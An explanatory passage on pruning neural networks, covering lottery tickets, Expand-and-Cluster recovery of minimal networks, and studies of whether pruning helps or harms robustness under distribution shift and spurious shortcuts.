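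Re-estimating the statistics can also destroy a solution that is already robust. Suppose a network with batch normalisation has learned |x| exactly from inputs between −1 and 1, with stored means of zero, and is correct for every x when it uses its stored statistics. If new inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 3, their standard deviation is three times as large, so re-estimation divides every signal by an extra factor of three. The network then outputs 1 at x = 3 instead of 3. Re-estimation is safe only if the correct answer doesn't depend on the overall level and scale that normalisation removes.

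## Can a large network be trained and then cut down to the minimal one?

Spare units make training more likely to succeed, and the designer can remove them afterwards by pruning, which means setting individual weights to zero or deleting whole units. Pruning is meant to combine a large network's better chance of fitting the training data with a minimal network's lack of capacity for shortcuts.

### Lottery tickets

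Pruning a trained network doesn't show whether the smaller network could have learned the task by itself. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this with the following procedure:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest weights in each layer permanently to zero.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
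5. Train again, and go back to step 3 to remove more.

Frankle and Carbin's first example was an MLP with 266,000 weights and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, trained on handwritten digits. They removed about 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so 15 rounds left 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% of them. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest error on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, it still did about as well as the full network. They call such a subnetwork, with its original starting weights, a winning ticket.

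With newly drawn starting weights, the same 21% of connections took about 2.5 times as long to train as the ticket, and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. The ticket's success therefore depends on its starting weights as well as its connections.

In Brutzkus and Globerson's XOR task, a network with 20 hidden units almost always starts with at least one unit for each of the four input patterns. If we keep one unit per pattern and return those four to their starting weights, we get a minimal network that covers all four patterns. But a four-unit network with fresh starting weights usually lacks a unit for at least one pattern.

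In the digit experiment, small networks could still learn from new random starting weights. Every network with at least 5% of its weights left reached 100% training accuracy, though those with new starting weights learned more slowly and had somewhat lower ordinary test accuracy. In two of three convolutional networks, moderately pruned versions with new starting weights even matched or beat the full network. The smallest useful tickets for handwritten digits had almost 10,000 weights, and no one knows how close that is to the minimum.

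Springer and Kenyon saw their minimal network's low success rate as consistent with the lottery ticket hypothesis, but they didn't prune a larger network to look for a ticket. Frankle and Carbin, who proposed the hypothesis, also conjecture that large networks train well because they contain more possible tickets, but they describe this idea as untested.

The procedure doesn't save computation either, because finding the 3.6% ticket takes 15 rounds of training on larger networks. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency, scalability and the lack of agreed experimental settings among the open problems.

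### Minimal circuits inside larger XOR networks

If a network is small enough, we can check whether it contains a minimal solution. The informal experiment mentioned earlier on slightly oversized XOR networks did this with sigmoid units. Networks with two hidden units usually got stuck with three of the four rows of the truth table right. The first run with three hidden units got all four right.

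The experimenters trained the three-unit network 20 times. In about 70% of the runs, they could delete one hidden unit and the network would still classify every row correctly. If that means 14 of 20 runs, the 95% interval is 48% to 85%.

In at least one of the other runs, two hidden units computed the same logic function and each supplied half of the signal to the output. Deleting either one broke the network, but deleting one and doubling the other's output weight restored it. That run contained a minimal solution, but deletion alone would have missed it. A method for cutting networks down therefore has to merge duplicate units as well as delete useless ones.

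These checks covered only the four training rows. They show that the smaller network still fits those rows, but not whether its answers on other inputs are the same as or better than the larger network's.

### Recovering a known network from larger ones

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, developed a method that merges duplicates systematically. They assume that students wide enough to train well can imitate a teacher network almost perfectly. Each teacher unit must then appear in every student, possibly as several copies whose output weights add up to the teacher's. The student's other units cancel out or contribute something simple, such as a constant, and they usually differ from one student to the next. The method uses this difference:

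1. Increase the students' width until training brings the error close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starts.
3. Pool the units from all the students' first hidden layers and group those with nearly the same incoming weights.
4. Replace each group that recurs across enough students with a single unit, and discard the rest.
5. Repeat this for any further layers, then train the small network a little more.

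Their hardest tests used 150 artificial teachers with one hidden layer of two, four or eight units, which produced XOR-like and checkerboard patterns. Students of the same size as the teacher often got stuck. With students four times as wide, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers (79%) almost to the limit of machine precision. It found exactly the right number of units in 111 of these and kept at most four too many in the other seven. The failures were concentrated among teachers with many hidden units relative to their inputs.

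For one teacher with four inputs and four units, none of 20 exact-size students reached zero error, but Expand-and-Cluster recovered a four-unit network with zero error from students twice as wide. That doesn't prove that starting wider takes less computation than restarting at the exact size. Training 20 students of twice the width takes about as much computation as 40 exact-size runs of the same length. If each exact-size run had a 5% chance of success, which is compatible with no successes in 20, 40 runs would have an 87% chance of at least one success. However, restarting requires knowing the right size in advance, whereas Expand-and-Cluster finds it.

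Martinelli and colleagues also recovered teachers of 64 to 256 units that had learned to classify images. In ten of 15 cases the recovered network was at most 10% larger than the teacher, but for a ReLU teacher trained on small colour photographs it was 92% larger. In a test on handwritten digits, none of three pruning methods, including lottery tickets, matched both the teacher's size and its outputs. Pruning individual weights often left units that the teacher didn't have.

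The method should remove some of the spare units that are dangerous under distribution shift. A unit that is inactive on all the training data can have almost any weights, so it is unlikely to recur across students. But the method recovers the teacher's rule whether or not that rule is robust. If the teacher is a large trained network that has learned a shortcut, an accurate small copy will use the same shortcut.

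### When a cut repairs a network and when it damages it

The |x| example shows why pruning has no single effect on robustness. The network

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1)

fits |x| on the training range from −1 to 1 but is wrong beyond 1. Pruning the smallest weights wouldn't single out the third unit, because its weights are as large as the others'. Pruning the unit with the lowest average output on the training data would remove it, and the network would become correct everywhere.

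Now suppose that the correct rule does get steeper above 1, and that one training input in 1,000 lies there. The third unit still has the lowest average output. Removing it repaired the network in the first case, but here it makes the network wrong on every input above 1, even though the average error hardly changes.

Pruning also can't help if the shortcut requires every unit. In the two-unit network ReLU(1.5 − x) − 1.5 + 2·ReLU(x), removing either unit ruins the fit to the training data and leaves the network no closer to |x|.

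### Pruning and rare cases

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found damage of the second kind in large convolutional networks. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, average accuracy fell slowly, but the effect on individual classes was uneven:

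| Weights pruned | Accuracy | Classes affected significantly more or less than average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At the 5% significance level used for each class, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone. The 68 classes at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, but the 637 at 90% are much stronger evidence.

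Pruning reduced accuracy more under distribution shift. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell relative to the unpruned network by 5% on ordinary images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% on images with shot noise, a kind of random speckling. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's excess capacity helps with unusual inputs.

Some of the apparent damage may come from poor labels. Human reviewers found that the label was wrong or impossible to determine for 20% of the images on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed, compared with 9% of other images.

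### Pruned networks that did better

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that such losses come from the pruning method rather than from the network's small size. They compared six methods on five convolutional networks trained on small photographs, removing 50% to 95% of the weights, and tested the networks on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

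Gradual pruning made the networks less robust, as Hooker and colleagues had found, and so did pruning once after training and then fine-tuning. Lottery-ticket-style methods moderately improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness. One of them resets the learning rate to its earlier value but keeps the trained weights, so its networks get more training than the unpruned ones, which may explain part of the gain.

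The largest gains in robustness came from methods that never train the weights. These methods start with a large random network and use the training data to choose which weights to keep. The resulting networks were often more robust even when their ordinary accuracy was slightly lower. At high levels of pruning, they did better when the original network was larger, so the extra weights helped the search even though most of them were removed.

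Coping with corrupted images is a different kind of robustness from coping with a shortcut that stops working. *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) studied shortcuts using networks that had to recognise coloured handwritten digits. The colour usually indicated the digit in training but was random in the test, where an ordinary network reached only 58% accuracy.

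A linear example shows why removing weights might help. Suppose one input always equals the label (−1 or +1), while each of 100 spurious inputs equals it 90% of the time in training. A classifier that averages the spurious inputs is almost never wrong in training. With the squared weights adding up to 1, its output is typically about 8 away from the decision boundary, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the correct input. Training that favours a wide margin will therefore put most of the weight on the spurious inputs. If the classifier can use only one input, it must use the correct one to avoid training errors.

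Zhang and colleagues searched for a robust subnetwork by leaving the trained weights unchanged and learning which ones to keep. When they searched using digits with random colours, they found a subnetwork that recognised digits much better than the full network did. Retraining that subnetwork from its initial weights also worked better than training the full network. But the search used information about the test distribution, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it an "oracle".

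Their practical method searches with the training data instead, and it also improved on the full network. In one of the two training sets, 10% of the images had random colours, which gave the method some useful evidence. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a test of the method on collages in which the shortcut always worked during training. The full network had learned to ignore the robust feature completely, and the subnetworks were no better than chance at using it.

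### What explains the disagreement

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Data that guided the choice | Shift | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | The smallest weights, gradually | Ordinary training data | Corrupted and unusual photographs | Worse |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues, gradual pruning | The smallest weights, gradually | Ordinary training data | Corrupted photographs | Worse |
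| Diffenderfer and colleagues, lottery tickets | The smallest weights, with retraining | Ordinary training data | Corrupted photographs | Somewhat better |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues, untrained weights | Random weights that hurt accuracy | Ordinary training data | Corrupted photographs | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues, oracle | Weights not needed to recognise digits | Digits with random colours | Random colours | Better |
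| Zhang and colleagues, practical method | Weights chosen by a learned mask | Training data with some exceptions to the shortcut | Random colours | Better |

Because the first two rows agree, much of the conflict is about the pruning method. The experiments on colours also test a separate property, since a network can lose its sensitivity to colour and still handle noise badly. None of the rows isolates the effect of small size, because the researchers also changed the training procedure or the data. The pruned image networks were also probably far from minimal.

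Later research has tried to choose weights that help in several settings. *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)* (Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian) describes a training method that favours features a network reuses across several training sources.

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, apply a similar idea to individual weights by checking whether each weight's gradients from different training sources have the same sign. To score a weight, they multiply the signs for every pair of sources, average the products and reverse the sign of the result. With three sources, the score is −1 if all the gradients agree and +1/3 if one disagrees. Weights with a lower running average of this score are more likely to be kept.

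They applied this to a pretrained ResNet-50 without retraining the remaining weights, and tested it on images from a source left out of training. The table gives the average accuracy over five data sets and the results for two of them:

| Weights pruned | Five data sets | Photographs and drawings | Animals in camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 85.7% | 54.2% |
| 20% | 65.9% | 85.8% | 53.2% |
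| 40% | 65.9% | 87.8% | 51.1% |
| 60% | 63.8% | 87.2% | 48.2% |
| 80% | 62.2% | 86.0% | 46.4% |

The average gain of 0.2 percentage points is too small to settle the disagreement, especially with only three seeds per setting. Pruning helped on the photographs and drawings but hurt at every level on the camera-trap images. Sazdar and colleagues claim that their networks keep over 98% of the unpruned accuracy after losing 80% of their weights, but the figure calculated from their averages is 95%.

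Even when small subnetworks are robust, pruning may not be the cause. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links both robustness and compressibility to the learning rate. If a high learning rate produces both, the full network may already be as robust as the pruned one. Experimenters would need to test both networks under the same distribution shift to tell whether pruning made any difference.
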